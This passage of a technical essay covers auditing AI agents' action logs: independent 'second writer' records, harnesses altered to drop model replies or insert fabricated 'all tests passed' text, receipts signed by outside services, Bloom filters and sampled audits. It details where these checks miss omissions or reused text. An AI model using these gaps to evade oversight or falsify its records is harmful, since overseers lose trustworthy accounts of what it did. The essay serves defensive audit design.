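The authorisation server holds no grant for the fourth email, but the policy covers only emails that the agent sent, and the records don't establish who sent this one. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict is therefore "undecidable". The press email, tx-23, also lacked a grant, but the agent's own log showed who had sent it.

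Nobody would have known to ask about a fourth email without the gateway. The firm could avoid the ambiguity by having the gateway record which program connected to it, or probably by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use. Either way, the second writer has to record enough to tie each action to the agent.

An auditor should compare the two logs in both directions. Looking up each gateway entry in the agent's log finds omissions, and looking up each agent entry in the gateway's log finds fabricated entries. In this example, an auditor who looked up only the agent's entries would find a match for all three emails and miss the fourth.

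### Sixteen frameworks without a second writer

*Hearsay*, published in September 2026 and revised in November, examines whether sixteen agent frameworks keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model read each framework's source code and had to cite a file and line number for every verdict. The model found none that keeps such a record. Three keep an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself writes the log. The other thirteen keep no such log. A model from another vendor also found no independently checkable record, and agreed with the first model on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

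The researchers then made a harness write false records. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding tool, and modified the tool to leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs. In another 14 runs, it added a paragraph in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs. This result was almost inevitable because the harness hashed whatever it wrote, so the test illustrates Zhao's argument more than it adds evidence for it.

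The results for SWE-agent, another coding harness, are more informative because nobody had tampered with it. Over 28 runs, the model made 412 tool calls, of which 37, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent accepts only one call per turn. If the model sent several, or used an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

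These two causes explain 35 of the 37 missing calls. Since SWE-agent had refused those calls, the records may still be accurate about what ran. But an auditor who wanted to know what the model had tried to do would be misled, and could not detect the gap from the record. The researchers found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

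### What a careful reader notices

Perhaps a good enough reader could spot a false record without needing a second one. To test this, the researchers made one change in each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding a piece of text. They then asked three language models and a panel of people whether each record was altered:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
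| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The same models understood the records well, correctly naming the software fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of the evidence for their answers rested on more than the agent's own words.

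The researchers refined the alterations over five rounds to make them hard to notice, so clumsier edits would be easier to catch. Newer models might also do better. Still, a missing reply leaves no odd wording to find. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse, flagging 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

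### Comparing two records in both directions

Every harness has to call the model and act on its environment. The researchers put a separate recording process at each of these points. A proxy logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model. In the environment, a second process logs each program that starts, its exit code (a number that shows whether it succeeded) and each file that changes. Together these entries form a ledger that the harness cannot edit.

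A program then splits the harness's record into pieces, each consisting of one model reply, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. It runs two checks:

1. It looks for each piece of the ledger in the harness's record. If the ledger has three tool calls and the record has one, the harness left out two.
2. It looks for each piece of the record in the ledger. If the record contains a reply that the tests pass and the ledger has no such reply, the harness invented or rewrote it.

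The program needs a splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format. It also needs a short list of exemptions for text a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. It doesn't need a language model to judge whether the record seems plausible.

The researchers first tried the checks on new records in five formats, and then on runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance:

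| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged as containing invented or rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Five formats, some exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of 1 flagged record in 115 makes the checks look too good, because with only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the checks flagged 37 of those 115 clean records. The 0 flagged of 84 is much better evidence because nobody could adjust the rules to fit those records. The checks also flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with the ledger of an unrelated run, so the rules were not simply too lenient.

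The search for omissions correctly reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records, where SWE-agent had dropped calls. With the two harnesses added later, it flagged 6 of the 56 clean records because one harness had stored shortened copies of long files. An auditor would have to investigate these 6 false alarms.

One of the two missed alterations changed a test result from failed to passed in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the model-side ledger has no copy to compare it with.

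Environment-side records also help when a harness gives the model false results. The researchers built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the model-side ledger, so the ledger was wrong too. Checking the environment's exit codes identified all 11 runs in which this happened and flagged none of the 14 runs with unaltered results.

In another test, a language model received the rules and the ledger and tried to add false text that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run, because the program checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. With a one-line fix, the program caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

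These results are good, though they come from fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. The harness did not control the ledger, but an operator running the test environment could have rewritten it. To address this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. These copies matched the ledger byte for byte, so the provider could act as a true second writer for everything that passes between harness and model, but not for files and programs. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls.

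### Receipts from the service that received the call

A model provider knows what the model asked for, but the service at the other end of a tool call knows what arrived. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that this service should write the record. His protocol, Sello, is for an owner whose agent runs on somebody else's servers, such as a customer who rents a booking agent from a hosting company. It works like this:

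1. The agent receives an authorisation token, a signed file that gives it permission to act. The token contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The agent calls a service, such as an airline's booking system, and presents the token.
3. The service checks the token's signature and then carries out or refuses the request.
4. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
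5. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
6. It submits the signed receipt to a public Merkle log. Independent witnesses co-sign the log's roots, so the log's operator cannot quietly replace them.
7. Later, the owner computes the hash of the token and searches the log for receipts labelled with it. The owner checks the inclusion proofs and signatures and decrypts the receipts.

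The signed token has to include the owner's key. Otherwise, a compromised agent could give the service a different key, and the owner couldn't read the receipts. The hosting company cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the airline's signing key. If someone steals that key, whether a receipt still counts depends on when the log accepted it, because the thief could backdate the time written inside the receipt.

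A receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the action. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds. If every action in the fleet of 1,000 agents were a call to an outside service, the receipts would total about 4.7 GB a day, and the owner could verify them in under an hour of computing time. The services would upload the receipts over their own connections, so none of this data would cross the remote site's slow link.

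#### Where receipts fall short

The most basic of the limits Figuera acknowledges is that the protocol produces no receipts for actions that involve no outside service. An agent that deletes files on its own machine leaves the same empty log as an agent that does nothing. Figuera suggests that chosen services could issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one would raise suspicion. He has not specified how, and an operator could block the heartbeats too.

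A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If the action it describes would have involved several services had it really happened, missing receipts from the others may suggest that the receipt is false, but they don't prove it. The protocol assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

The log can omit receipts from what it returns to the owner. If it holds twenty matching receipts and returns only ten, each of the ten has a valid inclusion proof, but none of these proofs shows that ten more exist. The owner could download the whole log and search it, or have services submit each receipt to several independent logs, but the current version of Sello requires neither.

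Receipts also sacrifice some privacy. Encryption hides a receipt's content, but the name of the signing service and the hash of the token stay readable, so anyone watching the log can see which services an agent used under one token and roughly when.

The largest practical obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and expects it to stay there unless regulators require receipts, payment systems make settlement depend on them, or customers pay more for services that issue them.

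Payments look like the easiest place to start, because payment companies already keep records for their own purposes. *Cedulon* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, compares an agent's signed spending receipts with the payment system's list of settlements. This finds both payments without receipts and receipts without payments. The result is unconditional only if the verifier obtained the payment system's key separately and stated which period the audit covers.

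### The case for relying on a sealed log

People who prefer sealed logs can accept all of this and reply that they are solving a different problem, in which an attacker takes over the agent's machine partway through. The recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, protects only entries made before the takeover. Crosby and Wallach call this property forward integrity and state that their own system cannot stop anyone from logging junk.

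Forward integrity is useful in many ordinary disputes. If an intruder hijacked an agent on Tuesday, the sealed entries from Monday are still good evidence of what the log held before the attack. An honest operator can also use the seal to show that nobody edited the log after a client complained. An outside party only has to hold a short hash. Even this would improve on current practice, since *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

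In Crosby and Wallach's design for tamper-evident logs, the untrusted logger only stores events, which come from separate machines that are honest when they submit them. In a typical agent deployment, the harness both creates and stores the events. An operator who adopts Crosby and Wallach's tree but lets the harness create every event gets the efficient proofs but loses the separation between the logger and the source of the events.

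The privacy objection is harder to dismiss because a second writer has its own copy of information about the user, and that copy can leak or end up in court. In *Hearsay*, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, mostly because it kept a copy of each record. The independent observer's rows took up only 0.08 times as much, but they still contained the text of replies and tool calls.

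Often an existing party can be the second writer. The mail gateway already handles every email, and the model provider already receives every prompt. Using their records for auditing changes how long they keep the data and who can ask for it. A gateway that keeps delivery details for two years is a much greater risk to a client than one that deletes them after a week. *Hearsay* also retrieved the provider's copies within a day of each call, and a customer who pays a provider not to store prompts would have no copy to retrieve.

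Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the audit rule needs. For the email policy, these would be roughly the sender, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. This seems like a good compromise for narrow claims such as "every external email had a grant". It would not let an auditor check whether the harness rewrote the model's replies, because that requires the text or a digest of it.

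### What would settle the dispute in a given deployment

Whether a sealed log is enough depends mostly on whom the auditor suspects. If the operator is trustworthy and the concern is a later intruder, a sealed log with frequent anchors is enough, as long as the harness records reliably. If the auditor suspects the operator, it depends on whether the agent can do anything that matters without a party other than the operator recording it.

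An engineer can test whether an agent's traffic can bypass the proxy that logs it. In the *Hearsay* runs with rules fixed in advance, each harness ran in an isolated network whose only way out was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it in 84 runs. Similarly, a firm with an email agent could block all outgoing mail that doesn't pass through a logging gateway, and let only the gateway hold the password for the mail account. If the agent can also post files to a website, the gateway's log will include every email but not those files.

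Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recording at five points that an agent can hardly avoid: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. A separate witness at each point numbers the events that pass through it. If the log has events 41 and 43 but not 42, an auditor knows something is missing. Numbering works only for traffic that reaches a witness, and only if nobody can renumber the events afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder can renumber events undetected inside one organisation's systems, so they call for several organisations to keep records that an auditor can compare.

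A gateway can also lose records by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run and saves its decision before answering. If the save fails, the service returns no decision, and agents under the strict setting do nothing. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the service's components over 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the log. Shaw then set the database to confirm each save before the data was on disk, and crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had received disappeared from the log, but every hash chain still verified.

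The log in Shaw's system records decisions rather than completed actions. In the experiment, 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline, when a strict client would already have refused the call. An auditor who read each "allow" as an executed action would count actions that never happened. The experiment also assumed that no call bypasses the service and that the service's operator is honest. The service would count as a second writer only if someone other than the agent's operator ran it.

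Saving each decision before answering also takes time. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could record a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays grew too long. The fleet of 1,000 agents averages 116 actions a second, so it would need at least two such logs, and more at busy times. A faster server would help, but the operator would still have to accept that agents stop working when the gateway does.

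Some deployments have no suitable gateway. A vehicle out of coverage operates its own brakes and doors, and nobody else is there to keep a record. Another company could supply a sealed recorder, but the auditor would have to trust that the operator had not tampered with its wiring. For cases like this, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends reporting who checked the record, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the agent, and any assumptions the two share, rather than simply labelling the record "verified".

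## Sending a Bloom filter in place of the log

An auditor who holds only a Merkle root cannot look anything up in it. To find out whether an agent emailed a certain address, the auditor has to ask the operator, who then learns what the auditor is investigating and may reply that the records are gone. The auditor could search a list of hashes without the operator, but for the fleet of 1,000 agents that list takes 320 MB a day.

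A Bloom filter is a bit array that allows the same search in far less space. Looking up an item gives either "certainly absent", which is always right, or "possibly present", which is sometimes wrong. If the auditor can accept a 1% error rate, the fleet's 10 million daily records need a 12 MB filter, a twenty-seventh the size of the list of hashes. The remote site's 100-kilobit link would carry the filter in 16 minutes, compared with seven hours for the hashes.

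A filter also helps an auditor check that something never happened, which an inclusion proof can't do because it shows only that a record is in the log. A result of "certainly absent" means that the harness never inserted the item, and the auditor can check any number of items without telling anyone.

### Sixteen bits and three hash functions

The array starts as all 0s. To insert an item, the harness hashes it with several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the auditor hashes it the same way and reads the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the harness never inserted the item, because inserting it would have set that bit to 1.

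Here is a filter with 16 bits and three hash functions, after an agent has read a folder and emailed a client:

```
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15
bit        0  0  1  0  1  0  0  1  0  0  0  1  0  0  1  0
```

| Step | Action | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | Read folder 12 | 2, 7, 11 | Three bits become 1 |
| Insert | Email the client | 4, 7, 14 | Two more bits become 1 |
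| Look up | Email the client | 4, 7, 14 | Possibly present |
| Look up | Email a newspaper | 4, 9, 11 | Certainly absent, because bit 9 is 0 |
| Look up | Delete folder 12 | 2, 4, 14 | Possibly present, although nobody deleted it |

The last row is a filter false positive. The two real actions happened to set all three bits that the deletion would have set.

An auditor can look up an item in the filter only if they can reproduce it exactly. Nobody outside the firm could reproduce a full record, because it includes the result, an identifier and the time to the second. The harness would therefore have to insert shorter items, such as the agent, tool and recipient together, or the agent and the attachment's hash. Somebody has to choose these combinations in advance, and inserting three per action would triple the size of the fleet's filter to 36 MB.

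Anybody who obtains a filter built from unsalted hashes can test guesses against it. A secret salt prevents this, but it also stops an auditor who doesn't know the salt from looking anything up. The best compromise is probably to mix a secret key that only the operator and the auditor know into every hash.

### How often a lookup is wrong

Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004), in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, derive the error rate as follows. Suppose the harness inserts *n* items into an array of *m* bits, using *k* hash functions that pick every position equally often. A single hash misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*. The harness computes *kn* hashes in total, so the bit is still 0 at the end with probability

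(1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*) ≈ e^(−*kn*/*m*).

A lookup for an item that the harness never inserted goes wrong if all *k* of its positions hold a 1, which happens with probability

*f* = (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

For the small filter above, with two items, three hash functions and 16 bits, this gives about 3%. Counting the bits in the array gives the same result, since five of the 16 are 1 and (5/16)³ is about 3%.

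More hash functions give each lookup more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the array with more 1s. To find the best number, write *p* for the share of 0s, e^(−*kn*/*m*). Then *k* = −(*m*/*n*) ln *p*, and

ln *f* = *k* ln(1 − *p*) = −(*m*/*n*) · ln *p* · ln(1 − *p*).

Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves this expression unchanged, and its minimum is at the midpoint, *p* = 1/2. A filter therefore works best when half its bits are 1, which takes *k* = (*m*/*n*) ln 2 hash functions. Each position that a lookup reads then holds a 1 half the time, so *f* = (1/2)^*k*. To reach an error rate of ε, the filter needs *k* = log₂(1/ε), and its size is

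*m*/*n* = log₂(1/ε) / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 log₂(1/ε) bits per item.

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% needs 9.6 bits per item and seven hash functions. Each further tenfold cut in that rate adds 4.8 bits per item, or 6 MB a day for the fleet. The filter's size doesn't depend on the length of the records.

The operator has to choose *m* before knowing how many actions the fleet will take that day. If a filter sized for 10 million actions had to hold 20 million, its error rate would rise from 1% to about 16%. A cautious operator would pick a larger array and waste some of it on quiet days. Scalable Bloom Filters, which Preguiça and Hutchison helped design, avoid the need to choose a size in advance by growing as items are added, while keeping the error rate under a fixed maximum.

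### Smaller filters, and filters without errors

Broder and Mitzenmacher also show that a Bloom filter uses 44% more space than the theoretical minimum. A filter with error rate ε accepts the *n* inserted items and up to a fraction ε of everything else, so one pattern of bits can represent many different sets of *n* items, but only a limited number. Because there must be enough patterns to cover every possible set, any such filter needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per item.

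Newer structures come closer. The table compares them at an error rate of 1 in 256, for which the limit is exactly 8 bits:

| Structure | Bits per item | Fleet's daily total | Accepts items one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted list of shortened hashes | 31.3 | 39 MB | Yes |
| Bloom filter | 11.5 | 14.4 MB | Yes |
| Xor filter | 9.8 | 12.3 MB | No |
| Binary fuse filter | 9.0 | 11.3 MB | No |
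| Ribbon filter | 8.1 to 8.8, depending on settings | 10 to 11 MB | No |
| Lower bound | 8 | 10 MB | |

Xor, binary fuse and ribbon filters all give each item a fingerprint, here an 8-bit hash. The software fills a table with values chosen so that, for every inserted item, combining certain cells gives that item's fingerprint. For any other item, the result matches by chance one time in 256. The software has to solve for the whole table at once, so it needs every item before it can start.

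That is fine for a digest that an operator sends once a day, but switching from a Bloom filter to a binary fuse filter would free the slow link for only about four minutes a day. A vehicle that might get a signal at any moment is probably better off with a Bloom filter, which is ready to send after every action. Bloom filters are also easy to merge if the agents use the same array size and hash functions. The merged filter has a 1 wherever any of the individual filters has a 1.

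The operator can shrink the list of hashes by storing only the gaps between the sorted values. This takes about 9.5 bits per item, less than the Bloom filter needs, but the auditor has to unpack the list before searching it. The operator can also compress a Bloom filter before sending it, if it starts out larger and emptier. In an example from Broder and Mitzenmacher, an array with 48 bits per item and three hash functions compresses to just under 16 bits per item. Its error rate is 0.022%, about half the 0.046% of an ordinary filter with 16 bits per item.

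A filter cascade removes the errors altogether, as long as somebody can list every item that anyone might look up. CRLite, a system that lets a browser check whether an authority has revoked a website's certificate, is the best-known example. Its builder proceeds like this:

1. Put all revoked certificates into a Bloom filter.
2. Look up every valid certificate in that filter, and put those that wrongly come back as "possibly present" into another filter.
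3. Look up the revoked certificates in the new filter, and put the ones that wrongly come back as "possibly present" into a third.
4. Continue until a filter produces no more errors.

The browser checks the filters in order until one returns "certainly absent" or the cascade ends. The stopping point shows whether the certificate is valid. This method works because Certificate Transparency's public logs supply a list of certificates to test.

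No such list exists for agents, which can email any file to any address. One might exist for a narrower question, such as which agents opened which files. With 1,000 agents and 100,000 files, there are 100 million possible pairs, and a cascade could show exactly which ones occurred. But a plain table with one bit per pair would also be exact and would take only 12.5 MB, so the cascade would save little for a fleet this busy.

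### Tracing a packet back through the network

Engineers were using Bloom filters as evidence before anyone wanted to audit AI agents. Around 2000, an attacker could disable many routers and operating systems with a single well-aimed packet and give it a false source address. In 2001, *Hash-Based IP Traceback*, by Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues, proposed that every router keep a Bloom filter of the packets it had forwarded, so that a victim could trace an attack back to where it entered the network.

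Storing whole packets was impractical because a router with 16 of the fastest links of the time would have needed 1.2 TB for one minute of traffic. Snoeren and colleagues' routers instead hash 28 bytes of each packet, which are the header fields that stay the same along the route and the first 8 bytes of content. Those bytes are enough to tell nearly all packets apart. In a sample of almost a million packets from a university's Internet connection, only 0.00092% had the same 28 bytes as a different packet.

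The router inserts each packet into a Bloom filter with three hash functions and 5 bits per packet. With packets averaging 1,000 bits, the filters take up 0.5% as much space as the traffic, so the minute that needed 1.2 TB would fit in 6 GB. For a small router with four links, Snoeren and colleagues calculated 47 MB a minute, and for a large one with 32 fast links 23.4 GB. (Both figures are about twice 0.5% of the links' one-way capacity, presumably because traffic flows in both directions.)

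To trace a packet, the system looks it up in the filter of the router nearest the victim, then in the filters of that router's neighbours, and continues backwards wherever the result is "possibly present". Someone has to request the trace within about a minute, before the routers overwrite their filters.

A full filter at 5 bits per packet has an error rate of 9.2%, which is high for evidence but tolerable here because each router uses its own hash functions. If one router wrongly appears to have forwarded the packet, its neighbours' filters usually return "certainly absent" and the trace goes no further in that direction. Snoeren and colleagues simulated attacks on the network of a large Internet provider with about 70 main routers, allowing error rates of up to one in eight. On a path of *n* routers, the traces wrongly included far fewer than *n*/7 routers on average. An auditor with one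 filter from one operator has no neighbouring filters to check it against, and so needs a much lower error rate.

The design was also meant to protect privacy. Anyone who broke into a router full of stored packets could read terabytes of other people's traffic. Snoeren and colleagues argued that filters do not help an eavesdropper, because nobody can read a packet's contents out of them.

#### From whole packets to excerpts

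Traceback requires the complete packet, but an investigator looking for an employee who leaked a document may have only a paragraph of it. *Payload attribution via hierarchical bloom filters* (Shanmugasundaram, Brönnimann and Memon, 2004) describes a system that takes an excerpt and finds which machines sent and received it. In *ForNet*, a talk on a related project, Memon gave another reason for storing such summaries: investigators could keep them for much longer than raw traffic.

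Hosseini and Jahangir (2019), in *An Effective Payload Attribution Scheme for Cybercriminal Detection*, explain how the 2004 system works. It cuts each packet's content into blocks of equal size and inserts each block into the filter with its position, so that a later search can check whether blocks were adjacent. It then inserts the blocks again, joined to an identifier for the flow (the pair of machines communicating), and keeps a plain list of all flows. Because an investigator's excerpt may start in the middle of a block, the system tries every possible alignment. If the excerpt seems to be present, the system tries it with every flow on the list to find out who sent it.

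The 2004 system reduced the data 39-fold with relatively few errors, but Hosseini and Jahangir object that researchers had tested only whether an excerpt appeared in the traffic, not whether the system named the right machines. In their own tests, this kind of system wrongly named many flows, because each flow on the list is another chance for a false positive. They say this is why nobody had put these systems into practice.

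The same thing would happen to an auditor trying to find out which of the fleet's 1,000 agents sent a certain email. With a filter that has a 1% false-positive rate, testing all 1,000 would wrongly flag about ten agents.

Bloom filters have worked better in forensic tasks that only check whether an item is on a list. In March 2024, MISP's *Poppy a new Bloom filter format and open source project* described a filter of about 700 MB that covers all of Hashlookup, a database of hashes of known files.

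### SPEX and the solver that skips work

In Snoeren and colleagues' system, a router's operator has no reason to falsify the record of what it forwarded. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bloom filter to check a company that might save money by skipping some of the work it was given. A customer sends tasks, which may include calls to AI models, to that company's machine, called the solver, and an honest verifier checks the result.

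Their example is a task that adds up the prime numbers at given places in the sequence of primes. For the first ten places the answer is 129. The protocol works like this:

1. The solver computes each prime, adds it to the total and inserts it into a Bloom filter with an agreed error rate. Each prime is one "computational state".
2. It sends the total, the filter and the number of items it inserted.
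3. The verifier looks up random values to estimate the filter's error rate, and rejects the filter if the rate is too high. Otherwise the solver could send an array of nothing but 1s, in which every lookup succeeds.
4. The verifier compares the number of items with the number of inputs.
5. It picks a random sample of the inputs, recomputes those primes and looks them up. A single "certainly absent" means that the solver fails.

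The solver itself reports the number of items, but the verifier could check it, because the share of 0s in a filter gives a good estimate of how many different items were added.

Suppose a task has 10,000 states, and the solver skips 5% of them and inserts random values in their place. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a state the solver computed, so the solver passes all 100 checks with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The filter's own errors hardly change this. At an error rate of 1%, the solver's chance of passing is still about 0.6%, and at 10% it is 1%.

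The same 100 checks are much less likely to catch a solver that skips fewer states. A solver that skips 1% of the states goes undetected 37% of the time, and one that skips a single state goes undetected 99% of the time. Dallachiesa and colleagues call the share of states that the verifier samples, here 1%, the "confidence level". The name is confusing because this share is the chance of catching a solver that got exactly one state wrong.

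They prefer Bloom filters to Merkle trees because lookups are quick and the solver doesn't have to send a path of hashes with each state. Whether this saves space depends on the size of the task. With 10,000 states, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate takes 12 KB, while a Merkle tree would need about 45 KB of inclusion proofs for 100 checks. With 10 million states, the filter grows to 12 MB and the proofs only to 77 KB. A tree would also tie each state to its position in the computation, while a filter shows only that the state was included.

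#### A solver that computes everything and lies

A solver could compute every prime, build a perfect filter and then report a false total, which sampling the filter would never reveal. Dallachiesa and colleagues therefore add a separate check, in which the verifier reruns the whole task with some probability and compares the results. If the verifier reruns half of all tasks, a solver that reports one false result has a 50% chance of going undetected, and a solver that reports ten has about a one in a thousand chance of going undetected every time.

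This check does not use the filter. The paper acknowledges that the filter also does not help with a single-step task, because the verifier can compare the outputs directly. SPEX's filter is useful against laziness in tasks with many steps that the verifier can repeat separately.

#### Hashing an agent's plan

Recomputing a state works only if the verifier gets the same value as the solver. AI models often give slightly different results on different hardware, and any difference changes the hash completely. For numbers, SPEX rounds each value and hashes every rounded value within a tolerance, so two results that are close enough always share at least one hash. For text, it uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It measures how far an embedding is from a set of reference points and hashes the order of those distances, two at a time. Texts with similar meanings should share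 most of these hashes.

The part closest to auditing agents concerns plans. A model told to transfer one bitcoin if certain conditions hold might plan three function calls to verify the conditions, execute the transaction and log it. SPEX would extract these calls with their inputs and hash them by one of the methods above. Dallachiesa and colleagues argue that the model's explanations may vary from run to run while the calls stay the same.

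They offer no test of that, and it seems doubtful for anything longer than three steps. An agent that reads its inbox twice may find different messages the second time and have good reason to act differently. A more basic problem is that a verifier can ask a model to plan the transfer again but should not carry it out again, so a matching plan shows what the model probably proposed but not what the harness did.

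The paper describes SPEX as "orders of magnitude cheaper, faster, and simpler than existing methods" but contains no measurements. Part of the claim is plausible, because recomputing 1% of the states takes about 1% of the original computation and filling a filter takes almost none. An experiment would have to show whether SPEX would be faster on real agent workloads at an error rate that a customer would accept.

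### Fixing the filter before anyone asks

In SPEX, the solver must send the filter before the verifier picks its sample, because a solver that knew the 100 chosen states could compute those and skip the other 9,900.

An operator under audit has the same temptation with a filter as with any other commitment, so it should send the filter soon after the period the filter covers. If the link is too slow, the operator can publish the filter's 32-byte hash immediately and send the filter later.

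The hash functions also have to be fixed in advance. Suppose the rules require a safety check that the agent never ran. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an operator who could choose the hash functions afterwards would need about a hundred attempts, on average, to find a set that made the missing check appear as "possibly present". However, fixing the functions does not stop an operator from deliberately inserting items for actions that never took place.

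Broder and Mitzenmacher recommend Bloom filters where space is scarce and users can limit the harm from false positives. An auditor can limit that harm by asking for the record behind each "possibly present" result. An operator that has also published a Merkle root can open the record and prove that it was in the log. But the operator may reply that no such record exists and the result is a false positive. With a 1% false positive rate, this will sometimes be true, so an operator can also use it as an excuse to withhold a real record. A rate of one in a million would make the excuse much less believable, but would require sending 36 MB a day for the fleet.

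Even a correct filter, sent on time, leaves out most of what a log contains. It doesn't record the order of items, because an item sets the same bits whenever the harness inserts it. The operator could send a separate filter for each hour, which would take about the same total space. But an auditor searching the whole day would then make 24 lookups, with a 21% chance of at least one false positive.

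The auditor also cannot read an action's arguments from the bits. They can test whether a suspected address received an email, but they cannot use the filter to find addresses they don't already suspect. The filter doesn't record repetition either, so an agent that sends the same email 500 times may leave the same bits as one that sends it once. A counting Bloom filter, which replaces each bit with a small counter, usually of 4 bits, would give a rough idea of the number, but the fleet's filter would grow from 12 MB to 48 MB.

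Omitted actions are the most serious gap, as they are for a sealed log. If the agent sends an email that the harness doesn't record, a query for it can return "certainly absent" because the email was never added to the filter.

A filter can still make it easier to use a second writer. A mail gateway could look up each email it delivered in the operator's filter, if both sides write the items in exactly the same form. A result of "certainly absent" would prove that the harness had left that email out, and the gateway would not have to show the operator its own log. At an error rate of 1%, this would catch 99 out of 100 omitted emails on average.

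## Committing to everything and checking a random sample

A Bloom filter helps an auditor who already has a particular email or file in mind. An auditor with no specific suspicion can instead ask to see a random sample of full records after the operator has committed to all of them.

The operator publishes a Merkle root for the day, and the auditor then picks perhaps 3,200 positions in the tree for the operator to open. The operator can't know in advance which positions the auditor will pick, so any false record in the log could be among those checked.

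For the fleet of 1,000 agents, these openings total about 9 MB. The remote site's 100-kilobit link would carry them in 12 minutes, while the whole log would take more than eighteen days. The auditor reads only 0.03% of the records. An opened record also shows the recipient, the time and the approval, so the auditor may notice a kind of wrongdoing that nobody thought to look for.

### The odds of catching a false record

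Suppose a fraction *p* of the committed records are false, and the auditor can recognise a false record on reading it. A record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor draws *k* records independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The auditor therefore catches at least one false record with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) say in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. This is correct, since the chance that every check misses the false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 4.1%. That chance does not depend on the size of the log, so 3,200 checks work as well on 10 billion records as on 10 million if the same share is false. If a share *p* of the records is false, an auditor needs roughly 3/*p* checks for a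 95% chance of detection.

But 0.1% of the fleet's daily log is 10,000 false records, and much of what an auditor worries about is far rarer. A single email to a newspaper is one record in 10 million. For numbers this small it is better to use the exact formula for drawing without repeats, which Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply to chunks of a model's computation. If *b* of *M* records are false and the auditor draws *s* of them, the chance of missing every false one is

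*q* = C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. With one false record, the chance of catching it is simply *s*/*M*, here 3,200 out of 10 million, or 0.032%.

| False records among 10 million | Chance that 3,200 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Data to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 3,000 | 8 MB |
| 1,000 | 27% | 30,000 | 83 MB |
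| 100 | 3% | 295,000 | 820 MB |
| 1 | 0.03% | 9.5 million | Practically the whole log |

Repeated audits can catch wrongdoing that continues, but they may take a long time. An agent that sent one forbidden email every day would escape daily audits of 3,200 records for eight and a half years on average. Lim and Yong report the same problem on a smaller scale. They split one run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks, always check the two at the ends, and draw three of the other 161 at random. A single bad chunk in the middle has a 1.9% chance of being drawn, and it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of catching it.

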